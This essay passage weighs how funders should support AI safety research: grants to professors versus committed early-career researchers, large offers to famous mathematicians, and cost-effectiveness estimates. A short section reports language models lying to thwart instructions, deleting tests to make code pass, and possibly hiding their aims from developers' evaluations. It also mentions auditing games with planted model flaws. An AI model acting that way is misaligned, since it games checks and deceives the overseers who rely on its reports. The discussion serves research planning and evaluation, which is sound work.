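Ryan Kidd, a co-author of the MATS report who also had a budget for small grants, thought this sounded like an argument for more exploratory doctorates. He pointed to a description of the doctorate as three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, which is enough time to try two or more ambitious projects under a hands-off supervisor. TsviBT replied that this would work only for someone who did not care what anybody around them thought, including the supervisor. A funder should therefore tell students in writing that the money is for finding new approaches to the core problems of alignment. It should also explain that journals, conferences, reviewers and professors can't judge success, because no part of academia is organised around those problems. Students could still seek academic approval, but it would not count towards the grant's purpose.

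The Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship shows how hard this would be. It requires a supervisor who confirms support for the student's work on existential safety. TsviBT called the requirement reasonable but suspected that professors had an incentive to say yes to a student who brought funding. TsviBT knew a little about the work of about a dozen professors on the institute's list and guessed that perhaps "1.5ish" of them would happily support truly exploratory work. Another commenter would have recommended three or four, provided they agreed at the outset that the student need not publish. These are guesses about professors' private attitudes, and TsviBT asked for evidence either way. The other commenter also thought that funding a doctorate was a poor choice for a funder who wanted new approaches, but a better one for a funder who wanted steady progress with current methods.

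Habryka's comments on Turner provide a little evidence that academic standards may distort even a committed researcher's work. Turner had proved theorems about when AI systems would seek power, and Habryka regretted their formal, academic presentation because it led readers to overestimate what the results showed. He had often seen this in work that researchers did partly to make the field look legitimate. However, academic standards also teach researchers to write clearly and defend their claims.

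Kidd answered that young researchers need more than money and time. Even with a much larger budget, he wasn't sure he would give them unconditional stipends for one to three years if they lacked mentors, useful feedback, support and access to the most capable AI models. A newcomer working alone can spend a year on an idea that an experienced colleague would have shown to be wrong in an afternoon. In a separate comment on TsviBT's criticisms, included in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd agreed that new researchers shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early in their careers, and said he would like some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding. He still thought that good mentors and criticism from peers were incredibly valuable.

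They agree that grants should last longer but disagree about whether anyone experienced should guide the work, because they disagree about how much today's researchers know. If mentors already have useful ideas that mainly need careful testing, a motivated junior researcher with a good mentor can contribute a lot, and most people who could get into a machine-learning doctorate anywhere might be worth funding. If nobody yet has a promising approach, as TsviBT believes, a mentor's feedback will often steer newcomers back towards methods that won't work. A funder who is unsure could pay for a few people to work without mentors and still support mentoring for everyone else.

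### Today's students as tomorrow's supervisors

Mentors are scarce whichever of these views is right, and supporters see this as a reason to fund young people, who can become supervisors themselves. A student funded today might be a professor with students in six or seven years. Having chosen the subject early, that student should also be less likely than an established professor to drop it when a grant ends. Steinhardt was committed to safety before he became a professor, and by the time of the scholarship debate, the scholarship's proposer was recommending him to students as a supervisor. But he is one success, and we can't tell from his case how many others left research or never got a faculty job.

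Short programmes can create mentors faster. When the Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS $316,000 in 2022, the programme lasted eight weeks and had a handful of mentors. By 2023 it had 15, and in 2025 Kidd reported that 115 prospective mentors had applied for its summer programme. Not all of them will have been suitable, and guiding someone for a few weeks is easier than supervising a thesis. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of publications on the subject up to late April 2026, still describes senior people as scarce.

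### Telling commitment from talk

This case depends on funders recognising commitment, which its proponents know is easy to imitate. The Long-Term Future Fund required a strong interest in a priority area from people who wanted money for training or a career change, but it accepted as evidence an application that showed familiarity with the field, which an applicant could gain from a few weeks of reading. Habryka worried that some people would apply because they expected little supervision and thought they could get away with little progress. One purpose of paying less than industry was to deter them.

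Kidd has made a similar argument about MATS. He thinks safety programmes should pay less than technology internships, even if they are harder to get into, because giving up salary is a "costly signal" of shared values. MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 and then to $30, mainly to support more people, after 85 per cent of the alumni it surveyed said they would accept $30. Accepting low pay is harder to fake than a personal statement, but an applicant with family money gives up little by doing so, while one with debts or children may have to refuse however much they care about the problem. Prestige can also attract ambitious people who would gladly take low pay for two months on the way to a well-paid job.

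Committed researchers might do the work without the money, a drawback Open Philanthropy also saw in some of the 2015 grants. It accepted this possibility in its own fellowship. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) invited students who already had funding to apply if the programme's mission and community appealed to them. The money may have changed little for those students, and the benefit would have had to come from the other fellows. One participant in the scholarship debate guessed that money accounted for only about 15 per cent of the effect of two comparable programmes at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on catastrophic risks.

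The Fund had also not published any evaluation of its training grants by 2023. Its managers said that informal internal checks suggested the grants were often useful, and that they were trying to arrange outside evaluations. In the meantime, they had to judge what each applicant would do without the money. The six-month interpretability grant went to Joseph Bloom. The manager who assessed it expected that, without the grant, he would look first for another funder and then for an engineering job at a safety organisation. The manager encouraged him to apply for such jobs, believing that people usually get more done in an organisation than alone. But the jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one, so the manager thought the grant was worth making.

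## The case that neither seniority nor commitment is the right test

The manager who backed Joseph Bloom could guess what he would do without a grant, but the grant was worth making only if someone could tell whether his research was good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks hardly anyone can. If he is right, the choice between professors and committed newcomers matters less than funders suppose, because hardly anyone can reliably judge the work of either group. Supporters of a more hopeful view think ability matters most, so a funder should find the most able people alive and pay whatever it takes to get them.

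### A field that cannot recognise progress

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky lists 43 reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 38 to 40 concern safety researchers and their funders.

In point 38 Yudkowsky argues that the problems that matter are currently out of reach, so the field has filled up with people who are content to work on something else. He says almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, publish a paper and get more funding. Since the field cannot tell this from real progress, he thinks another billion dollars would produce mostly noise and drown out the little progress being made elsewhere. Weak papers can do this harm because newcomers learn from them and the people who wrote them become reviewers. Cancer research has plenty of weak papers too, but clinical trials eventually show which drugs work. Yudkowsky thinks alignment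 has no equivalent, because the decisive test comes when an AI first becomes able to kill everyone, and if alignment failed then, nobody would survive to learn from it.

In point 39, on commitment, Yudkowsky says he worked out the dangers without anyone persuading him, and he finds it hard to expect real alignment work from people who waited for a convincing argument. He admits he doesn't know how to teach this ability. No funder uses so strict a test, and it would exclude many people who entered the field through a course or fellowship.

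In point 40, Yudkowsky discusses "legible geniuses", people with obvious achievements in fields where it is quickly clear whether a result is good. He thinks they may do less well without that quick feedback. They also chose a field where their talent would show, which may not be where it was most needed, and the rare ability he is looking for is probably as rare among them as anywhere else. He therefore doubts that paying them $5 million apiece would produce great alignment work. They couldn't tell good work from bad, and neither could their funders unless Yudkowsky evaluated everything himself, which he says he lacks the stamina to do.

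He concedes that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, have better odds than "a random bloke off the street". That is a low bar, but it puts him closer to those who favor early-career researchers than to those who favor professors. Elsewhere in the list he says that in a world that handled the problem well, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead. So he seems happy to recruit physicists, provided they come early and care about the problem.

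Later in 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their opinions on the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Two couldn't evaluate point 38 because the answer depends on where one draws the field's boundaries. Most rejected point 39, and one objected that every existing research field contradicts the idea that people must think of all the arguments themselves. The only comment on point 40 was "Not sure (what have we tried?)". These researchers work in the field Yudkowsky was criticising, so they had reason to think more highly of it than he did. But the question about point 40 was fair, because he gave no example of a funder who had tried paying geniuses and failed.

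### Paying the most able people to switch

Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggested paying people such as the mathematician Terence Tao or the champion programmer Gennady Korotkevich about $5 million to work on alignment for a year. Like some defenders of grants to professors, he relied on the idea that a few people produce most of the progress. He accepted that Yudkowsky's objection might be true, but thought the stakes justified testing it.

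Colbourn conceded that a funder might get more for its money by choosing promising students. At the 2018 price of a doctoral fellowship, $5 million would have paid for about 28. But he argued that many organisations already looked for such students, while nobody was competing for people at the very top.

It is also unclear whether money would persuade these people. Tao has already won millions of dollars in prizes, and a mathematician who mainly wanted to be rich could have gone into finance. Colbourn hoped that some would take the money to fund scholarships or institutes of their own. He also reported that the Chinese technology company Huawei had recruited four winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, but that all four were still working on subjects close to their earlier research. So money can change a mathematician's employer without changing the research,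 and funders have the same problem with professors.

Colbourn recognized that people chosen without regard to their interest in alignment might produce clever but irrelevant research that everyone felt obliged to take seriously. To reduce the risk, he suggested a two-week retreat, with a week of reading and a week of talks with alignment researchers, and longer offers only to those who showed genuine interest. He also considered asking for a rough research plan and continuing only if it addressed a core problem. These safeguards are sensible, but they bring back the test of commitment that the proposal was meant to avoid. They also require someone to judge whether a plan addresses a core problem.

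Colbourn privately approached people and organisations before publishing, but none would take the idea on. By March 2023 he still wanted someone to try it, but he thought a worldwide halt to developing highly capable AI was more urgent. His proposal remains untested. One commenter suggested that a cheaper way to attract good scientists would be to make AI safety less of a social scene around San Francisco and more of an ordinary research community that writes up its results to academic standards.

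### Paying sceptics to fail

Others thought that such offers would be worthwhile even if the research came to nothing, because they could change researchers' minds. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a post from spring 2022, took up a commenter's idea of paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment. Anyone whose solution alignment researchers couldn't "shoot down" would get another $100 million. The writer expected little progress, but thought that researchers who had tried and failed would be much more willing to call alignment a real, unsolved problem. The offers alone would cost $1 billion, the same sum that Yudkowsky thought would produce mostly noise.

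The plan depends on the researchers noticing that they have failed. One commenter expected a thousand people to come back with reasons why they had solved the problem, without understanding what was supposed to be hard about it. The writer also foresaw that some might take the money, do little and blame the vague question. Another commenter considered the reverse challenge, in which alignment researchers would have to convince the sceptics. The commenter expected to fail and still believe alignment was a real, unsolved problem, and thought the paid researchers would be just as slow to change their minds. Three months is also a short time to work on a deep problem, and a sceptic could fail without learning much about how hard it is.

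Conversation might achieve the same result for less money. One participant thought ten hours of honest discussion would have a decent chance of persuading someone who hadn't thought much about alignment, though not a settled sceptic. Another replied that this could not reach more than 10,000 AI researchers. A third suggested doing the paid version well with the 50 most influential researchers, which would cost $50 million at the same rate of $1 million each.

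### A theorist who accepted an offer

Scott Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin known for his work on quantum computing, is the clearest example of a well-known theorist who moved into alignment after an offer. Early in 2022 he wrote that he would need an absorbing technical problem to work on alignment. According to Colbourn, commenters on his blog then asked what it would take, and Jan Leike of OpenAI made him a serious offer. When Filan (2023) interviewed him, he was spending a year at OpenAI as a visiting scientist, and the stay became a two-year leave.

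Aaronson's best-known project at OpenAI was a watermark for AI-written text, a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can identify. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers, according to Aaronson's *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*. Google DeepMind deployed a very similar one, but people must apply to use the detector. A watermark may help expose cheating and fake text, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry that a highly capable system will turn against its makers.

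The offer may have had more effect on what Aaronson did next. By 2024 both of the men who had recruited him had resigned and OpenAI was breaking up his team. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson wrote that avoiding the subject for 15 years now seemed "a huge mistake", and that he planned to move some of his academic work towards safety and recruit students for it. Open Philanthropy supported this work with a grant of $1,650,000 over three years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of its giving. When Aaronson announced the grant, two doctoral students and several undergraduates were already working with him on subjects such as hidden backdoors in AI systems. He also wanted the group to help anyone in alignment who had a problem in theoretical computer science. The grant comes to $550,000 a year, so the $5 million that Colbourn would have paid one person for a year could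 support this group for about nine years.

Aaronson's case shows that a distinguished theorist can be recruited to AI safety without a fortune, but he was unusually easy to persuade. He had known about alignment for years, and one of his former students, Paul Christiano, was already a leading researcher in it. Aaronson has said he was following Christiano in bringing the theory of computation to AI safety. Christiano worked on safety part-time during his doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley, then left quantum computing to work on safety full-time. He helped start OpenAI's safety group and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Christiano's career fits Yudkowsky's concession about talented, interested young people, since his ability was already visible in a well-known paper he had written with Aaronson that grew out of a course project.

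### Rewards after the work

Yudkowsky said he had more hope, though not significant hope, for another approach, in which a funder credibly promises a lot of money to anyone who produces good work and pays only once the work exists. The funder wouldn't need to predict who would succeed or worry about redirection, since a professor who spent the time on something else would get no reward. Finished results would also be easier to judge than proposals.

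Researchers need money to live on before any reward is paid. If someone needs $100,000 for a year's work and has a one-in-20 chance of winning, the reward must be $2 million for the attempt to be worth $100,000 on average, and 19 out of 20 people will end the year with nothing. A tenured professor can take that gamble because the university pays the salary either way. A talented 24-year-old without savings usually can't, so rewards alone would favour established academics over the young people to whom Yudkowsky gives better odds. An investor could pay the young researcher now in return for a share of the reward, but would have to predict who will do good work.

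Researchers must also believe that the money will be available. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work on the risks of AI. FTX went bankrupt within months.

Colbourn suggested combining the two kinds of payment, with $5 million for a year's work on a well-specified problem and another $5 million for solving it. The Long-Term Future Fund's support for Alexander Turner was a more modest version, growing as its managers came to admire his work. This approach gives a newcomer something to live on and a reason to do well, but the first payment still depends on a guess, and the later ones depend on someone recognising good work.

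### Whether funders can judge the work

A mathematician can check a proof, and a second laboratory can repeat an experiment, but it is harder to judge whether a correct proof describes real AI systems or whether a successful experiment will matter for more capable ones. One commenter on the plan to pay a thousand researchers pointed out that Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both knew the subject extremely well, had never settled whether one of Christiano's proposals was a promising route to safe AI. Some people therefore suggested requiring both men to approve a winning solution, but the same commenter doubted that a thousand outsiders would see this as fair. Another commenter preferred a panel that would make final decisions by majority vote and tell researchers beforehand what it would count as progress.

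Large funders already use expert panels and pay in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to £1 million to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. Its advisers include Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). AISI has since announced the first 60 awards and put the project's total funding at £27 million. Such a panel can spot a faulty proof or a weak experiment, but Yudkowsky would say it can't tell any better than anyone else whether the work bears on the real danger.

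Funders have more evidence to judge by than they did in 2022, because researchers can now study capable systems that misbehave. In 2025 Aaronson wrote that experiments had already produced unequivocal cases of language models planning to thwart their instructions and lying about it. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* gave the simpler example of models deleting tests when asked to make a program pass them, which current models do less often than earlier ones. Developers can count the deleted tests before and after a change in training and soon see whether the change worked. This weakens Yudkowsky's objection to outsiders, since good machine-learning professors are used to this kind of feedback.

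But the count cannot show why the behaviour changed. A model might have stopped cheating, or it might have learned to cheat in ways that are harder to see. Another commenter argued that Anthropic's methods for checking its models depend heavily on the models being unable to hide their aims, and that the evidence becomes less reliable as models grow more capable. The commenter also thought Anthropic's own reports showed less assurance with each new model. The post's author was more hopeful, because developers only have to carry their methods from one model to the next, slightly stronger one. But if a model learns to hide its aims between one step and the next, the feedback will become misleading when developers most need it.

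Researchers can get feedback on how well they find hidden faults by planting some in models. A commenter in the 2022 discussion described graded challenges for interpretability researchers, partly inspired by auditing games, in which one team gives a model a flaw and another tries to find it. The bronze level would be achievable within a couple of years, while gold would require reliably detecting a model that was trying to deceive its examiners. Because the judges of an auditing game know what the flaw is, a funder could pay for success afterwards with little dispute over the result. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise unintentionally in training.

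## Where the views part, with a worked calculation

Supporters of a $5 million offer to a mathematician and of a $40,000 stipend for a student are making claims about the same quantity, namely the useful safety work that happens because of the money and would not have happened otherwise. One formula covers both:

Extra useful work = researcher-years bought × (share of time on the intended problem with the grant − share without it) × quality + effects on other people

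The difference in brackets is additionality. Quality compares a year of someone's work on the problem with a year of work by a good doctoral student in an established professor's laboratory, who scores 1. Effects on other people are the extra years of work by people the funder doesn't pay, as when a student picks a safety topic because a famous professor did. These effects can be negative. If Yudkowsky is right that weak papers mislead newcomers, funding such papers reduces the useful work that others do.

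People who favor funding professors expect high-quality work and large effects on other people, while those who favor committed early-career researchers expect them to spend most of their time on the right problem at a low price. Colbourn hoped for work so good that one researcher-year would justify $5 million, whereas Yudkowsky expects the quality to be close to zero for almost everyone, no matter whom the funder chooses.

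### One million dollars, spent two ways

The inputs in this example are hypothetical, because nobody has measured what share of their time students spend on the intended problem with or without a grant. Suppose a funder has $1 million and each student-year through a professor costs $100,000, so the money pays for ten student-years. The students spend half their time on the intended problem and would have spent a tenth of it there without the grant. If the quality of their work is set at 1, the grant produces 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) × 1 = 4.0 extra years of useful work.

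Committed juniors cost $70,000 a year, so the same money buys 14.3 years. They spend 90 per cent of their time on the problem, but they would have spent 60 per cent on it anyway because they already cared about it. They also get less help than the professor's students, so their quality is 0.7. The result is 14.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.7 = 3.0.

The professor comes out ahead, but changing one input can reverse the order. If most of the early-career researchers would otherwise have left the field, their share without the grant might be 0.3, which would double their result to 6.0. If the professor redirects most of the money and the students' share with the grant is only 0.2, the professor's result falls to 1.0.

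| Recipient | Researcher-years | Share with grant | Share without | Quality | Extra useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, grant changes much of the work | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Professor, mostly redirection | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Juniors, most would have stayed in the field | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Juniors, most would have left | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.0 |

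The two strategies tie at 3.0 when the professor's students spend 40 per cent of their time on the problem. The students would need to spend 70 per cent to match juniors who would mostly have left.

The juniors in this example are 30 per cent cheaper and 30 per cent less productive. The money that buys ten years of a good doctoral student's work therefore buys 14.3 years of theirs, which is worth the same (14.3 × 0.7 = 10). The two strategies are equal before adjusting for additionality, so their ranking depends entirely on the additionality shares.

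The formula also gives a target for Colbourn's proposal. At the professor's rate of 4.0 extra years per million dollars, $5 million would produce 20 extra years. To match that, a star who spends a whole year on alignment, and would otherwise have done nothing on it, would need a quality of 20. The citation figures for machine learning put the best researcher in a group of 100 at about 54 times each of the others, so a star would have to keep more than a third of that advantage after moving to a new subject.

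### How commitment can lower additionality

Committed researchers spend a larger share of their time on safety if they get the grant, which is why funders look for commitment, but they also spend a larger share on it without the grant. A funder who ranks applicants by commitment alone will therefore favour some people whose plans the money hardly changes.

A lack of other options lowers the share without the grant. The same stipend does far more for a committed student who would otherwise have to take a software job than for an equally committed one who has a funded place and a safety-minded supervisor.

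The same reasoning applies to professors. One who has already moved their laboratory into safety research will spend the money well but might have found it elsewhere, while one with no interest in safety may not change their research. The formula gives a higher value to funding a professor who is interested enough to change direction but would not do so without the money.

### Whether the prices are realistic

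*Cost of One Grad Student AY2021-22* (Eberhart, 2020) puts the annual cost of a graduate student in Duke University's computer science department at about $72,300. This includes about $33,000 in stipend, $4,400 in benefits, $12,100 in tuition and $22,800 in overhead, charged at 61 per cent of the stipend and benefits. For 2026–27, Duke's *Tuition, Fees and PhD Stipend Schedule* lists a stipend of $43,775, with benefits at 11.7 per cent and tuition at 34 per cent of the stipend. If the overhead rate is still 61 per cent, a student will cost about $94,000 that year.

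A philanthropic funder can pay less. Under Schmidt Sciences' 10 per cent cap on overhead, the student would cost about $70,000. But some universities offset part of this saving by contributing less to tuition. According to *Stanford will cover more tuition costs for research assistants* (2026), the university will pay 75 per cent of a research assistant's tuition on grants that carry full overhead, but only 40 per cent on other grants. Stanford estimates that raising its share from 55 to 75 per cent saves a laboratory about $8,500 for a typical student. At that rate, a grant with reduced overhead would have to cover about $15,000 more in tuition than one with full overhead.

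None of these figures includes computing or the professor's own time. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Stanford, which could cover both, came to about $111,000 per student-year, so $100,000 is a reasonable estimate for the example.

The $70,000 for a junior researcher is harder to defend. In 2021 Open Philanthropy chose four doctoral fellows from 397 applicants and expected to spend about $1 million on them over five years. A full year of support must have cost more than $50,000 per fellow, because the stipend and research allowance alone came to that much and tuition was extra. At that rate, the four fellows can't all have drawn five full years of support from the $1 million.

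Tuition can make a fellowship as expensive as a place in a professor's laboratory. Duke's listed doctoral tuition for 2026–27 is about $70,000 a year for the two main semesters in the first three years, and less than $10,000 a year after that. With summer terms included, the average over five years is about $51,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* adds $50,000 a year in stipend and research money, which would bring the total to roughly $100,000 a year if the university charged full listed tuition. A professor's grant at Duke would pay only about $15,000 of tuition for the same student.

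Postdocs don't pay tuition, and the University of Alabama at Birmingham School of Engineering's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026) budgets $71,233 for one, before overhead. The Future of Life Institute has offered $80,000 a year plus $10,000 for expenses, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid one independent researcher at a rate of $100,000 a year. A funder can therefore find a junior researcher for about $70,000, but that is near the bottom of the range.

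If the juniors cost $100,000 a year, their result falls from 3.0 to 2.1, or from 6.0 to 4.2 if most would otherwise have left the field. If the professor's students instead cost $70,000 a year, their result rises from 4.0 to 5.7. These price changes alter either result by a factor of about 1.4, compared with a factor of two for the juniors' alternatives and a factor of four for the professor's behaviour.

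### A published model with the same structure

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned a more detailed calculation of this kind. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The model weights a person's research time by job, ability, topic and productivity, adjusts for the chance that the person leaves AI, and discounts later work. It then adds up the result over a career and subtracts what the person would have produced without the programme.

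The modellers estimate that a very able doctoral student who receives $50,000 a year for five years produces 8.7 of these units, or 35 per $1 million. They estimate that a very able research scientist who receives $500,000 for one year produces 84, or 170 per $1 million. One year of work counts as 84 research years because they assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 before discounts.

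These totals depend heavily on the weights, most of which the modellers say came "second-hand following a short moment of thought". They count an hour of a professor's work as worth ten hours of a scientist's and 100 hours of a student's. The worked example leaves out any change in the professor's own research, which may be the professor's largest contribution under those weights. If the grant also moved 5 per cent of the professor's time to the intended problem for two years, that tenth of a professor-year would be worth ten student-years, compared with 4.0 from the students themselves. If a professor's hour is worth only ten of a student's, the same change would add 1.0 student-years. A funder who accepts the 100-to-1 weight should care more about what the professor works on than about what the students do.

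The modellers' figure for the doctoral student also counts only the period of funding. They weight a student at a tenth of a scientist during the doctorate and at about two thirds, on average, afterwards, so most of the value of training someone may come after the doctorate. This applies to a professor's students as well as to fellows.

### The four disputes that decide the matter

Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone can judge alignment work makes every total uncertain, but it affects the choice between professors and early-career researchers only if one group's work is worse than the other's. Four factual questions affect the ranking more.

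The most direct question is whether a grant changes what professors and their students work on. In the example, lowering the students' share from 0.5 to 0.2 removes three quarters of the benefit. One could test this by comparing grantees' papers before and after the award with those of similar professors who received no grant.

People also disagree about whether a professor's reputation spreads interest in safety to others. Suppose one student outside the grant spends half of each year on safety for four years and would otherwise have spent none. That adds 2.0 and raises the professor's total from 4.0 to 6.0, the same as for the juniors who would have left. If the professor redirected most of the money, it would take two and a half such students to reach 6.0. An effect this small could decide the comparison and still be very hard to detect, because a student who chooses safety may have several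 reasons.

The case for juniors depends on whether they stay in the field and find supervision. If poor supervision halves their quality to 0.35, their result falls from 3.0 to 1.5. But 14.3 years would support about three people for nearly five years each. If one of them then works on safety for five years longer than they would have without the grant, at a quality of 1, that adds 5.0, more than the original 3.0.

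Estimates can look much better when they count these later years. AI Safety Camp is a programme in which newcomers do research projects in small teams. In a discussion of *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, one participant assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 to produce and would do ten adjusted years of work. That gives 333 years per $1 million, nearly ten times the Center for AI Safety model's figure for funding a doctoral student. If the typical recruit left after two years, the estimate would be 67 years per $1 million.

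The value of those later years depends on how soon AI becomes dangerously capable. The modellers of the student programmes treat research a year from now as 20 per cent less valuable than research today, because early work on a neglected topic has more influence on how the field grows. They think 30 per cent is also plausible, but concede that some people value later research more because it can draw on more advanced AI models. At 20 per cent, five extra years of work starting five years from now are worth 1.1 years of work today, and at 30 per cent about 0.5. The same discount applies to students a professor might train long after the grant ends, and it favours people who can start research soon. Of the four student programmes in the model, a university group that included doctoral students ranks first when the discount is very high and joint last when it is very low.

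## Whether a grant changes what a professor works on

In the worked example, a professor's grant was worth four times as much when it changed the students' work as when it mostly paid for work already planned. The earliest evidence on whether grants change that work comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme.

### The 2015 programme

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, of which it planned to spend about $6 million on a first round of grants. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy read the proposals, decided that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded, and added money. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, it chose 37 teams and planned to award them about $7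 million over up to three years. Its current page on the programme gives the total as $6.5 million.

A good part of this money did not go to professors' laboratories. A centre at Oxford for research on AI strategy, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was to get $1.5 million, and four conferences and training programmes were to share about $449,000. That left roughly $5 million for the other 32 projects, an average of about $160,000 each.

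It is hard to tell from the summaries which of these projects were new directions for the researchers. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said his grant would "launch work" on AI systems that behave cautiously in situations their designers had not anticipated. Another project concerned program synthesis, in which a user gives a few examples and the computer writes a program to fit them. These tools can be too literal, for example by returning just "a" when asked for a word that starts with "a". The researchers wanted to borrow ideas from linguistics about how people work out what a speaker means. Getting a machine to do what someone meant is a central problem for advanced AI, but it is also a sensible next topic for a group that already studies program synthesis.

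Open Philanthropy had asked for work of this kind. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant, lists the research directions it found most promising, though with low confidence. They included AI systems that can explain their decisions, cope with unfamiliar conditions and recognise when they are uncertain. Professors were already working on all of these. Open Philanthropy thought it too early to know which directions would matter and wanted a wide range of experts to work on the problem, so it had little reason to object if some of them continued with familiar work.

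### What the funder concluded in 2017

A year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy sorted many of them into groups. Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the programme before he joined Open Philanthropy, thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the programme. Those nine are the closest the review comes to a count of projects that were both worthwhile and additional. Together, the 13 projects make up about a third of the 37.

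The funder was less enthusiastic about six policy and strategy projects. It thought some would probably have gone ahead anyway, and it would not have wanted to pay for them directly. It had similar doubts about whether its money was needed for the eight grants to people and organisations in effective altruism. The review puts no number on the complaint about technical researchers who carry on with their old work under a new heading, although that complaint bears most directly on professors.

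Open Philanthropy also tried to assess what its contribution had achieved. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the standard for funding when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That suggests that the programme had not run out of good applicants at $6 million. But the researchers wrote those reports themselves, and a project could go well even if it continued earlier work. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the programme would have paid for the eight projects without its grant, but by 2017 it thought the institute might have funded some of them by cutting other projects' budgets.

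Open Philanthropy's advice may have mattered as much as its money. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten went forward and four won grants. Open Philanthropy believed those four would have dropped out early without his support, but it did not say how they turned out. Howie Lempel, the programme officer who handled the grant, thought the results justified the money but was less sure they justified the substantial time he spent.

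In 2015, on the advice of the expert reviewers, the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which at least partly explains the small budgets that surprised the reviewers in 2017. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets contributed to this and to the small amount of deep learning among the winners. A grant that doesn't cover one student is of little use to a professor who would need a new student and a new line of work, but is easy to accept for one who can attach it to an existing project. The programme may therefore have favoured professors who could use the grant for existing work, the kind of applicant that the funder later worried about.

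The review is weak evidence about professors in general. Open Philanthropy was judging its own grant, the institute's staff read the text before publication, and the funder said it had low confidence in its ratings because it hadn't studied the projects in depth. It also left projects unnamed to protect reputations, so outsiders can't check its judgements. The worry about continued work deserves more weight than the praise, since a funder has little reason to invent a fault in its own grant.

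### What it costs to move a scientist

Medical research has better data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds ideas that scientists propose themselves, but it also calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each call. NIH staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they use these calls partly to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, so the topics are often neglected, as AI safety was in 2015. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses records of who applied, who won and what they published to estimate how much such calls change what scientists work on.

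To separate the effect of grant money from the quality of the people who win it, Myers (2019) compared equally good NIH proposals that had different chances of funding. Panels of specialists score the applications, which then compete for the budget of the institute responsible for a disease, such as the National Cancer Institute, so a proposal's chances depend partly on how much money that institute has that year. *Scientist led or mission oriented*, his summary for general readers, reports that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to the aims of the call. The grants therefore did change what people worked on, but both effects faded after four to five years.

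To estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on, Myers measured how far the text of each call was from each scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm that multiplies each topic's weight in one document by its weight in the other and adds up the results. A topic's weight rises with how often the document uses it and falls with how common it is elsewhere, so two documents score high when both deal often with the same rare topics. He then used data on who applied to infer how much extra money made up for a given extra distance.

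An example in Myers's appendix shows how small the distances are. Suppose a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, and an average one would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. To an outsider both are vaccine trials in monkeys, but Myers estimates that the virologist would need about a fourfold increase in expected funding to be as happy with the average project as with the close one.

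He estimated that scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. An abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, puts the fourfold increase at an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy paid Stanford annually for Percy Liang's group. A grant of that size would only double such a scientist's funding. The 2015 projects, at around $60,000 a year for three years, each came to less than a twentieth of $4 million.

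These prices probably overstate the cost of moving a machine-learning professor. A piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for a different topic, while the same computers can train an image classifier or test a chatbot for deception. But Myers also attributes the cost to scientists' specialised knowledge and their preferences about their work, which apply to machine-learning professors too.

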